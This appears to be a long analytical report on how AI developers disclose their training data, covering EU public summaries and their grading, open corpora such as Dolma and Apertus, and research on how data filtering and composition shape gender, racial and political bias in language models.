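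The only large public dataset OpenAI lists is Common Crawl, and it doesn't say which version it used. Common Crawl releases its archive in dated instalments, so a version number would let outsiders look up which pages were available for training. OpenAI also ticks the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets without naming any. If each dataset fell below the template's 3% threshold for naming, OpenAI must have used at least 34 public image datasets, and at least as many for audio and for video. That is possible, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI used that many or left out datasets it should have named.

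For public web datasets, OpenAI "takes steps" to respect the files in which site owners tell crawlers to stay away, where those signals are available. Such a file applies only to its own domain, so it doesn't cover copies of a text on other sites. If the midwife in Lagos had blocked OpenAI's crawler, her post could still have reached the model through the two sites that copied it, if those sites hadn't blocked it too.

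OpenAI ticks "Other" rather than yes or no on the question about commercial licences. It explains that it enters into "broad partnerships", which may include the right to display a partner's content in its products, access to private archives, or both. It confirms that it obtained other private datasets from third parties, covering text, images, video and audio, but describes them only as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

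OpenAI departs most clearly from the template in the section on crawling. The template requires a list of top domains, but OpenAI names none and instead gives categories, including patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". It names one crawler, GPTBot, and gives a collection period of about March 2013 to May 2026, although OpenAI was founded in December 2015. The period presumably includes pages that someone else crawled, but OpenAI does not say who.

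OpenAI's answers on user data are easy to misread. It ticks "no" for training on people's interactions with "the AI model" and "yes" for its other products, which include ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Conversations with earlier OpenAI models may therefore be in the training data, subject to users' privacy settings. The "no" seems to cover only GPT-6 Astra itself, which had no public users before its release.

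OpenAI is most specific about synthetic data. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as models that generated training text, and adds that specialised models, some from other companies, produced examples for languages and subjects where data was scarce. A model's writing in a less common language may therefore partly reflect how another model writes that language, which is relevant to bias. OpenAI does not identify the languages or the outside models. In the remaining fields, it mentions examples written by experienced professionals and measures against illegal content that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers.

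### Anthropic, Google and the California pages

Anthropic publishes a separate summary for most of its recent models. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades such summaries. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the lab's assessment of one of Anthropic's summaries, describes an approach much like OpenAI's. Anthropic names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and in the lab's view describes the crawled content in too little detail. It discloses less than OpenAI on two points, naming neither the services that supplied user data nor the models that generated synthetic data.

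Some of what is missing appears elsewhere, so a deployer who reads only the EU summary could miss it. Anthropic's notice on model training lists "physical texts" and private datasets from businesses among its third-party material. It also lists the kinds of conversation Anthropic may use: those that users submit as feedback, those it flags for breaking its rules, and those of users who have opted in. The notice and the materials quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which the index team compiled, also describe how Anthropic's crawler behaves. The crawler obeys opt-out files, avoids password-protected pages and identifies itself to site owners. Developers generally disclose more about how their crawlers behave than about what the crawlers collect.

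Google instead uses single documents to cover broad families of Gemini and Gemma models. The AI Accountability Lab objects in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that models within a family can differ significantly in their training, and that a shared document does not show which data went into which model. Separate summaries from Anthropic and Mistral often showed such differences.

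Mondaq reported that all three companies had posted pages under California's AB 2013 by 1 January 2026, with varying amounts of detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its generative systems as a group. It lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the total as "trillions of tokens". The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's page as a short summary that touches on each of the twelve required topics, and Anthropic's as more structured. Goodwin expects many other developers to copy these first efforts. A page about all of OpenAI's models is of little use to a deployer choosing between two of them. The EU summary is better at least in that it covers a particular model.

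### Grading the public summaries

The lab's method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which breaks the EU template into 242 checks. An assessor scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, and more important items carry more weight. The results feed into a transparency grade, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it. One assessor scored each summary and a second verified the scores.

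The grades measure the quality of the document. An assessor without access to the data cannot detect a plausible falsehood, so a dishonest provider could earn high grades with a well-completed form. The calculation also leaves out questions that don't apply. Bria, an image model trained only on licensed data, earned high grades partly because the template requires little information about licences.

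In January 2026, after an extensive search, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four public summaries and one similar document, for Microsoft's Phi-4. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. The Phi-4 document was sparse. Microsoft answered one question about its data with one sentence saying it follows all relevant laws on personal information. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, reported that the leading developers had still published nothing to assess. Some had put a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had already criticised this practice, citing Google's model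 card for Gemini 3 Pro as one example.

By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38. It judged that another 20 models lacked one, not counting older models whose deadline is in 2027. Most summaries received about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without a version, and Mistral did not name its crawler, so site owners could not know which crawler to block. The lab also objected to wording such as "may use" in descriptions of filtering, because it leaves readers unsure whether the provider filtered the data. The summaries took effort to find because providers often put them on help or legal pages, far from the model's other documentation.

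The numbers have since grown. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a running list, now includes 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without a summary. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek now have them too. Enforcement probably explains part of the growth, although some of the new summaries cover old Microsoft models such as Phi-1, which few deployers still use.

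| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

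Quality has improved much less than quantity. Fifteen of the 64 graded summaries received a B or better for transparency, and none of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

IBM and Writer had two of the three best scores in the 2025 index, yet the lab could not find a summary for four of IBM's Granite 4 models or for Writer's Palmyra X5 and X6. Being open with researchers and completing the legal form do not always go together. The lab calls this part of its analysis preliminary, since a variant of a documented model may not need its own summary. For example, it found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. This gap makes the synthetic data in GPT-6 Astra harder to trace, because OpenAI names only "GPT-5.6" as a source, without specifying the variant.

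### Reasons for secrecy

Lawsuits give developers a reason to stay vague. Wan and colleagues argue that copyright litigation discourages openness about training data, and cite the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A list of domains would help rightsholders prove that a developer used their work, which they have to do to win. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the EU's disclosure duty may inadvertently expose providers to legal claims. By August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no mention of the sources at issue in current lawsuits in the summaries it had read. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and Anthropic's summaries don't identify any scraped domains.

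Developers also want to protect trade secrets, as xAI argued in its case against California. The argument is fairly strong for data mixtures and filtering methods, which are expensive to develop and could be copied by a rival. It is much weaker for the version of Common Crawl a developer used, since any rival can download that public archive. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the version number, but a publisher could use it to check whether that version included its articles. Developers more likely leave it out because they fear litigation.

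Neither reason forces a developer to be silent. IBM is subject to the same copyright law as its American competitors, yet it earned every available point for its data. Stanford CRFM reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on data, computing power and other inputs as the rest. This is probably because corporate customers, unlike most consumers, ask where the data came from before they sign a contract. However, one company declined to take part in the index, saying that this kind of transparency is inappropriate for firms that serve enterprises.

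### Models with open corpora

Developers often call a model "open" when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces, but the weights alone reveal very little about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In the 2025 index, three of the most influential developers of open models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30 points out of 100.

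Some developers disclose much more. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public consortium, trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens and released the weights, data and training code. Hugging Face published the names and proportions of the datasets used in each of the three pre-training stages of SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Web text falls from 85% in the first stage to 63% in the last, while code rises from 12% to 24% and mathematics from 3% to 13%. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released OLMo 3 with its pre-training corpus, Dolma 3. It also published the smaller mixture it drew from that corpus for training, the processing code, and intermediate versions of the model.

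These releases include most of the information that commercial providers leave out. The SmolLM3 release shows how much weight each source had in training. With the OLMo 3 corpus, a researcher can search for Nigerian Pidgin and count the results, or rerun a language filter with a different threshold to see what text it would have kept.

Apertus also does well on broader measures of documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about documentation under the AI Act. The larger version of Apertus came first with 38 points out of 42, against an average of 26.9. Phi-4 shared third place with 31 points, although its training summary has the lowest grades on the AI Accountability Lab's list. A public body that relied on the total score could choose a model with good general documentation but almost none for its training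 data.

It is hard to tell whether open data makes a model less capable. None of these three models is among the most capable available, but they come from much smaller projects than GPT-6 Astra, so comparing them directly is weak evidence about the effect of open data. Mozilla puts the leading open-weight model only three points behind the best closed model on a general index of capability, but the developers of the best open-weight models mostly keep their data private, so those models don't settle the question either.

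Publishing a corpus makes a model worse only if the developer leaves out text it could not share or defend. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested one such restriction by training 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without text from websites that opt out of AI crawling. Leaving out this text made almost no difference to general knowledge, but performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the excluded sites included major publishers. The loss could be greater for the largest models, which need far more text and may have fewer substitutes for the excluded text.

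## What do developers disclose about reducing bias?

Developers publish more about how their finished models score on bias tests than about bias in the training data or what they did to reduce it. Testing the finished model is separate from measuring the data, for example by counting the documents that mention women. Both are separate from describing a mitigation, which is a step taken in the data or in post-training to reduce bias, such as adding text in Nigerian Pidgin.

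To judge an attempt to reduce bias, a reader would need to know what the provider changed, which groups the change was intended for, and how the same model scored with and without it. A count may reveal an imbalance without showing whether the provider corrected it. A description of a filter doesn't establish that the filter worked, and a good test score doesn't explain why the model did well.

### Llama 2's counts

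In its paper on Llama 2, a model it released in 2023, Meta reported how often pronouns and identity terms appeared in the pre-training data. Among documents with pronouns of the kinds it counted, about 51% used a form of "he" and 28% a form of "she". But among documents that mentioned gender or sex, 50% contained "female" and 39% "male". Meta suggested that writers may mark women's gender more often than men's, for example by writing "female doctor" for a woman but "doctor" for a man. Meta also acknowledged a Western skew in the data. "American" appeared in 69% of the documents that mentioned a nationality, and "Christian" was the most common religious term.

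Such counts are crude, because a thousand documents that mock female engineers add as much to the total as a thousand that praise them. The counts would still help a deployer decide where to test first, which most current documentation does not do.

Meta also explained why it had done relatively little filtering. It wanted the model to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and it worried that heavy filtering could accidentally remove text about some demographic groups.

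Meta published these figures without naming its sources. The share of documents containing "she" would not let a rival rebuild the corpus or a publisher find its articles in it, so the usual reasons for secrecy about training data hardly apply to demographic counts. Even so, the training-data statements for Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3 Pro contain nothing similar. Meta has also become less open. For Llama 4, it disclosed the size of the training data but little about what the data contained.

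### Descriptions of mitigation

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic writes that it used cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", but it does not specify what the classifiers looked for, so a reader can't tell whether any of them concerned bias. For post-training, it states a general aim of making the model behave according to the values in Anthropic's constitution, the company's published account of how Claude should act.

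OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an even shorter statement about data. OpenAI trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI also credits the model's better alignment (how closely its behaviour follows OpenAI's intentions) to changes that include "the composition of our pre-training data". This could be important because it means OpenAI adjusted the pre-training data to change the model's behaviour, but OpenAI does not describe the adjustment there or connect it to bias.

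Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists types of mitigation, including dataset filtering, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback. The list covers safety in general, so a deployer cannot tell from it which steps, if any, Google took to make the model treat social groups more equally.

Anthropic explains more about political bias than about other biases. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the behaviour Anthropic wants in political discussions and explains that the company trains Claude to have character traits that help it stay even-handed. Anthropic also adds an instruction about even-handedness to the system prompt, the standing text that Claude receives before each conversation on Anthropic's own website, and it publishes that prompt. A deployer that connects to the model directly writes its own system prompt, so the instruction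 does not automatically protect that deployer's customers.

### Anthropic's test results

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) consists of short stories about people from different social groups, each followed by a question. In one story that Anthropic quotes, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The ambiguous version doesn't provide the answer, so the model should reply that it is unknown. In a longer version, the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names.

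A positive bias score means that the model's errors lean towards stereotypes, and a negative one means that they lean away. Anthropic reported these results:

| Model | Correct, answer in the text | Correct, answer not in the text | Bias, answer in the text | Bias, answer not in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 89.9% | 100% | −0.91% | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 100% | −2.00% | 0.02% |
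| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.1% | 99.9% | −1.84% | 0.10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 98.6% | 1.77% | 0.55% |

Mythos 5.1 almost never guesses from a stereotype when the text leaves the answer open. Its remaining errors are mostly on questions where the story contains the answer, about one in ten of which it gets wrong. Anthropic explains the slightly negative score as a small tendency to reply "cannot be determined" more often when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype. If the 78-year-old had been the forgetful one, for example, the model would be slightly less likely to say so. Stereotypes learned from web text would have the opposite effect, so this tendency probably comes from post-training, though Anthropic does not identify a cause.

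BBQ covers age, race, gender, disability, socioeconomic status and other attributes, but Anthropic gives a single score for all of them. A lean towards stereotypes about disability could cancel out a lean away from stereotypes about age. Anyone deploying a recruitment tool would need the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues intended for model cards.

The improvement over Mythos 5 is also hard to attribute to any particular measure. The two models differ in many ways, and Mythos 5.1 is more capable in general, so the improvement may come from better comprehension of the stories. Anthropic has also updated its software for running BBQ, so scores in earlier system cards differ slightly from those in the table.

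To measure political bias, Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides on 150 topics. Another Claude model grades whether the two answers in each pair are similar in depth and quality. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3% of pairs, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1%. Anthropic traces the gain in even-handedness to requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests that the model try to persuade the user.

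Anthropic tests the model with and without the public system prompt. This is the closest thing in its card to a controlled test of a bias mitigation, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters and the published instruction is the main relevant difference between them. The test isolates only the effect of the prompt, and there is no similar comparison for the training.

Using Claude to grade Claude invites doubt, so when Anthropic introduced the test, it also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. The score therefore depends partly on what the grader accepts as an adequate answer. A high score for political balance is not evidence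 of how a model treats women or disabled people.

### OpenAI's test results

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a test of whether the model treats users differently because of their names. A user gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. An older model, GPT-4o, rates whether the differences between the responses reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI says these ratings are consistent with those of human raters.

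The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because an earlier small model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased responses to them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. If the model showed harmful differences on 5% of the test, the reported figure would be 0.5%. The estimate's accuracy depends on the factor of ten, which OpenAI does not justify in that section. OpenAI presents the results only as a chart and describes no mitigation alongside them.

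The test also covers only one distinction, between typically male and typically female names. It is closer to real use than BBQ because the model responds to a user's request instead of answering multiple-choice questions, but results from writing fairy tales may not hold for hiring decisions.

The chapters on model safety, hallucinations and alignment in the newer GPT-6 Astra card include no equivalent test, though they give detailed results on jailbreaks, health advice and deception. A deployer moving from GPT-5.6 to Astra cannot learn from those chapters whether the difference between Brian and Ashley grew or shrank.

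OpenAI also tested GPT-5 for political bias. It gave the model 500 prompts, measured the answers against its own rulebook for model behaviour, and reported a 30% reduction, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. OpenAI calls political bias an open research problem with no agreed definition. Its percentage and Anthropic's therefore measure different things, so a deployer cannot use them to rank the two companies' models.

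Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro gives results for policy violations, tone and unjustified refusals, but no score for differences between demographic groups.

### IBM and OLMo 3

IBM describes its data processing in much more detail. For its first Granite models, it published the sequence of steps, including a classifier that scored each sentence for hate, abuse and profanity so that IBM could filter documents by score. This step addresses only part of the problem, because a corpus without insults can still describe every nurse as a woman. IBM's high transparency score is evidence that it explains what it did to its data, but not that it reduced bias.

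Deployers can check OLMo 3's data without relying on the developer's description, because the corpus and processing code are public. A researcher could, for example, repeat Meta's pronoun counts on the corpus before and after a filter. Running a bias test on the model versions released from before and after post-training would help show whether a difference arose in pre-training and whether later training reduced it. Anthropic's bias scores come from the final model, so they don't separate the effects of the two stages.

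This work takes time and expertise that many deployers lack. Access to the data allows people other than the developer to find out whether a model is fair, though it doesn't make the model fair.

### What EU authorities can ask for

The template for the EU's public summary has no field for bias, whether measured in the data, reduced by the provider or found in the model. A provider could include this information under "Other relevant information about data processing", an optional field at the end. OpenAI entered "N/A" there for GPT-6 Astra.

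The European Commission's Model Documentation Form has an item for any methods used "to address the prevalence of identifiable biases in the training data", with a recommended length of 200 words. Like most of the form's details on training data, the answer is intended for the authorities on request, not for downstream providers.

The item also requires less than its title suggests. The title refers to detecting biases, but providers only have to describe their methods for addressing them, "if any", so a provider that did nothing can say so and still complete the form. Providers do not have to report which groups they considered, what they found or whether the methods worked. They can also leave out tests of the finished model, because the item covers only the acquisition and processing of data.

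Providers can share more. In the code's Transparency Chapter, the European Commission encourages signatories to consider publishing all or part of their documentation, and two hundred words on bias would be easy to publish.

### Mitigation in the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index does not fill this gap. In 2023 and 2024, its Data Mitigations group had two indicators, which covered personal information and copyright. Bias appeared elsewhere, as an example of an unintentional risk that developers should evaluate before release. For 2025, Wan and colleagues merged the group into the three indicators on data processing. A company can probably earn the points for these three by explaining how and why it removed duplicates, without mentioning bias.

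Wan and colleagues also found that companies test their models extensively but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Such overlap matters for BBQ, whose questions have been public since 2021, because a model trained on them might answer them well without being any fairer in conversations or decisions.

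### How much the usual wording commits a provider to

Some of the sentences in these documents are specific enough for an outsider to prove wrong. Most are not.

| Wording | Source | What the provider is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" | Anthropic, system card | Having used these methods for some purpose, not necessarily to reduce bias |
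| "curated and filtered for quality and safety" | OpenAI, EU summary | Some selection, by its own definition of quality and safety |
| "We work to train Claude to be politically even-handed in its responses" | Anthropic, article on political bias | An effort, with no minimum result |
| "in typical use, we expect our models to be less biased" | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 system card | A prediction about ordinary use, without a measurement of it |
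| "Output quality varies by language" | Anthropic, system card | An admission that some users get worse answers, without saying which users or how much worse |
| "Ambiguous bias scores are effectively zero for both models" | Anthropic, system card | A result on a public test, which anyone with access to the model can try to reproduce |

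## Can documentation of the data show whether a model will be fair?

Suppose two training corpora each contain 1,000 sentences, 500 about nurses and 500 about engineers. Every sentence has one pronoun, and each corpus contains "she" 500 times and "he" 500 times.

| Sentences | Even corpus | Skewed corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, "she" | 250 | 450 |
| Nurse, "he" | 250 | 50 |
| Engineer, "she" | 250 | 50 |
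| Engineer, "he" | 250 | 450 |
| Total "she" | 500 | 500 |
| Probability of "she" in a nurse sentence | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A reader could tell the two corpora apart from co-occurrence counts, which record how often two words appear near each other, but not from total pronoun counts like those Meta published for Llama 2. A model trained on the skewed corpus would predict best by giving "she" a probability of about 0.9 after "nurse".

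Researchers often express co-occurrence as pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated. In the skewed corpus, "nurse" and "she" appear together in 45% of sentences. Each word appears in half the sentences, so they would appear together in 25% by chance. The PMI is therefore log₂(0.45 / 0.25), or about 0.85. For "nurse" and "he" it is log₂(0.05 / 0.25), or about −2.32. In the even corpus, both values are zero.

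Like total counts, co-occurrence counts do not separate mockery from praise, and in longer sentences the pronoun may refer to somebody else. With full access to the corpus, a researcher could read the sentences and trace them to their sources, but would also need the data mixture. If all 50 sentences about male nurses came from one source, and the provider repeated that source nine times, the model would see 450 sentences with each pronoun, and the skew found in the files would not be present in training.

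### What a word list removed

What a provider removes can also skew a corpus. The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a public collection of English web text used to train models such as Google's T5. One of its filters deletes every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Keyword lists remain a popular way to filter training data, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

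Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made the same way but without the word list. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), so it tended to remove longer documents, which have more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small sample of removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

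To measure how much of each variety of English the list removed, the researchers used a statistical model, built from 60 million tweets and US census data, that estimates which variety a text is written in. Filtering with the list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures are approximate, because a model built on tweets may misclassify long web pages.

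But most of the shortage of African American English probably arose before the word list was applied. Such documents made up 0.07% of the finished corpus and, judging by the removal rates, would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. Either the crawl contained little of this text or another step had already removed it. One candidate is C4's language filter, which kept a page only if a classifier gave at least a 99% probability that it was English. The Lagos midwife's post scored only 0.95 without its Pidgin lines, so even that version would have failed the test.

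### Whose writing counts as good

Classifiers that score text for quality can have a similar effect without a list of forbidden words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. Text received a higher quality score the more it resembled the first group.

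They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which they could link to local data on income, education and population. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each factor had a modest effect when the others were held constant. For example, doubling local home values raised the average score by about one percentage point.

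These effects add up, though. The published coefficients imply a gap of about 12 points between a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees and one in an entirely rural county where 20% do, if the first also has four times as many pupils and is surrounded by homes worth four times as much. Even so, demographic factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so the classifier was responding mostly to other things. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

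The scores also had little to do with accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news sources. A provider that reports filtering "for quality" may therefore have selected text by subject and style, which would also affect whose writing remains.

### Does filtering change the model?

Neither audit trained a language model on the filtered text, so neither could measure how filtering affected a model's behaviour. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 (without its word list) and the Pile, varying the age, filtering and sources of the data. To measure toxic output, they gave the models prompts about topics including gender, race and religion, and counted how many continuations an automatic classifier rated as toxic.

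Quality and toxicity filters had opposite effects. The lightest quality filter removed 9% of C4 and improved question-answering performance by an average of 2.5%, but quality filtering also made models produce more toxic text. Filtering out toxic documents reduced toxic output but made models worse at recognising toxic language. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the data and lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. OpenAI's EU summary mentions filtering for both quality and safety, but readers can't tell from it which effect was larger, or whether either occurred.

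Statistics on the documents did not predict these results well. Quality filtering increased toxic output, perhaps because books scored high for quality but were also the most profane and sexually explicit source. But removing the highest-quality documents also increased toxic output, and removing Wikipedia, only about 2% of the Pile, increased it strongly.

These experiments are good evidence that filtering causes changes in behaviour, because the researchers controlled the training data. They are weaker evidence about bias, because text can be stereotyped without being toxic. The researchers also used the same classifier to select toxic documents for removal and to evaluate the models' output, and it sometimes labels neutral text as toxic.

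### Corpus counts and stereotypes

To study stereotypes, several researchers have compared counts in a public corpus with the output of a model trained on it. Dodge and colleagues asked a model derived from T5 to choose between members of 15 ethnic groups in questions such as who was a bad driver. It tended to link "Jewish" with positive answers and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from *The New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The researchers acknowledged they had not shown that the text caused the model's bias.

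In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison between OLMo 7B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its training corpus, Dolma. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then generated more than three million responses to prompts about, for example, an ordinary day in the job.

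Their main measure is the average distance from an even split between men and women. In the skewed corpus above, the distance is 0.4 for both jobs, because 0.9 is 0.4 away from 0.5. The average was 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the output of the base model (the model before any post-training), so the base model reproduced the imbalance and increased it. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the researchers counted individual words in the corpus but whole responses in the output, and discarded responses that mentioned both genders.

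After post-training, one version of the model had a distance of 0.25, the same as Dolma, even though it over-represented women in most occupations and Dolma under-represented them. Anyone comparing only the two scores would wrongly conclude that the model had reproduced the bias in its corpus.

The most detailed evidence comes from Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They used two sets of paired sentences that differ only in whether they fit a stereotype, such as calling the people of a country lazy or diligent. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall lean. For each pair, they also subtracted one PMI value from the other to measure how much more strongly the corpus linked the group with the stereotyped word than with the alternative. For nurses in the skewed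 corpus, the difference between "she" and "he" would be 0.85 − (−2.32), or 3.17.

The researchers repeated the comparison on versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, saved throughout training. At the start, when the models had learned nothing, the corpus statistics did not correlate with the models' preferences. From the 2,000th training step onwards, they consistently did, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation also appeared for most types of bias when each was examined separately. This timing makes it likely that the models learned many of the stereotypes from the corpus. Co-occurrence counts would therefore be worth publishing, because they indicate which stereotypes a model is likely to have learned.

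### A count that explained nothing

Other counts have not helped to explain a model's behaviour. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 to write short stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompt gave the worker's job and education but no gender, so the model had to choose one.

Each stage of post-training made women more common in the stories. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage and 3.14 times as high after the last. If half the characters in an occupation were women in the base model's stories, that share would rise to 70% and then to 76%.

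The researchers looked for an explanation in the 2.1 million examples used in the first stage. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, making up about 52% of the combined total. Mentions of the 15 occupations leaned towards men, whereas the stories had shifted towards women. Neither count explained the result, even though the researchers had every example. They did not search the data from the later stages for a cause, so the further increases remain unexplained.

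The effect of data from later training stages can be hard to judge by counting words. In preference training, developers give a model pairs of answers and train it towards the preferred one and away from the other. Thaler and colleagues found that both sets of answers used for OLMo 7B leaned towards male words, but the rejected answers did so more. They suggest that this difference may have pushed the model towards writing about women. A reader who had only the total count would have expected the opposite.

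### Why prediction from documents stays weak

All of these comparisons depended on public corpora. Developers of most commercial models keep even the proportions of their sources secret. Suppose a provider names both of the imaginary corpora from the start of this section but not how much it used of each. Its list of sources would be the same whether it used three parts of the even corpus to one of the skewed, which makes the probability of "she" in a nurse sentence 0.6, or the reverse, which makes it 0.8.

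Knowing the proportions would help less than this arithmetic suggests, because a trained model does not simply average its sources. Yahia and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on different mixtures of Dolma and a second web corpus, DCLM-Baseline. These were their scores on StereoSet, one of the two sets of paired sentences:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | Stereotype score |
|---|---|
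| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

The mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline had a higher score than either corpus alone. Filtering also had unpredictable effects. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, ranked by one quality classifier, raised the score on the other test, CrowS-Pairs, by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. The overall pattern of biases stayed similar across all 25 data recipes, so a provider might change its sources considerably without changing the model's stereotypes much.

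Chance also affects how biased a model turns out to be. Training starts from random numbers, which are set by a "seed". Yahia and colleagues compared ten small models trained on the same data with different seeds. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores differed by at most 3.94 points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the larger gap amounts to 14 pairs, but it is still a real difference between models whose data documentation would be identical.

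Random variation also makes the results for data recipes less certain, because the researchers tested only one seed per recipe. For example, removing any of the tested sources from Dolma raised the score for physical appearance. Every source probably didn't reduce that bias, so the model trained on the full corpus may have scored low by chance. The differences between the 0%, 25% and 50% mixtures in the table are also small enough to be largely random.

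Post-training adds to the uncertainty, as the OLMo results show, even where it leaves many of the original stereotypes in place. A document about pre-training cannot describe changes the provider made to the model months later. The EU summary covers all stages of training, but in too little detail to predict a change like the one in OLMo 3's stories.

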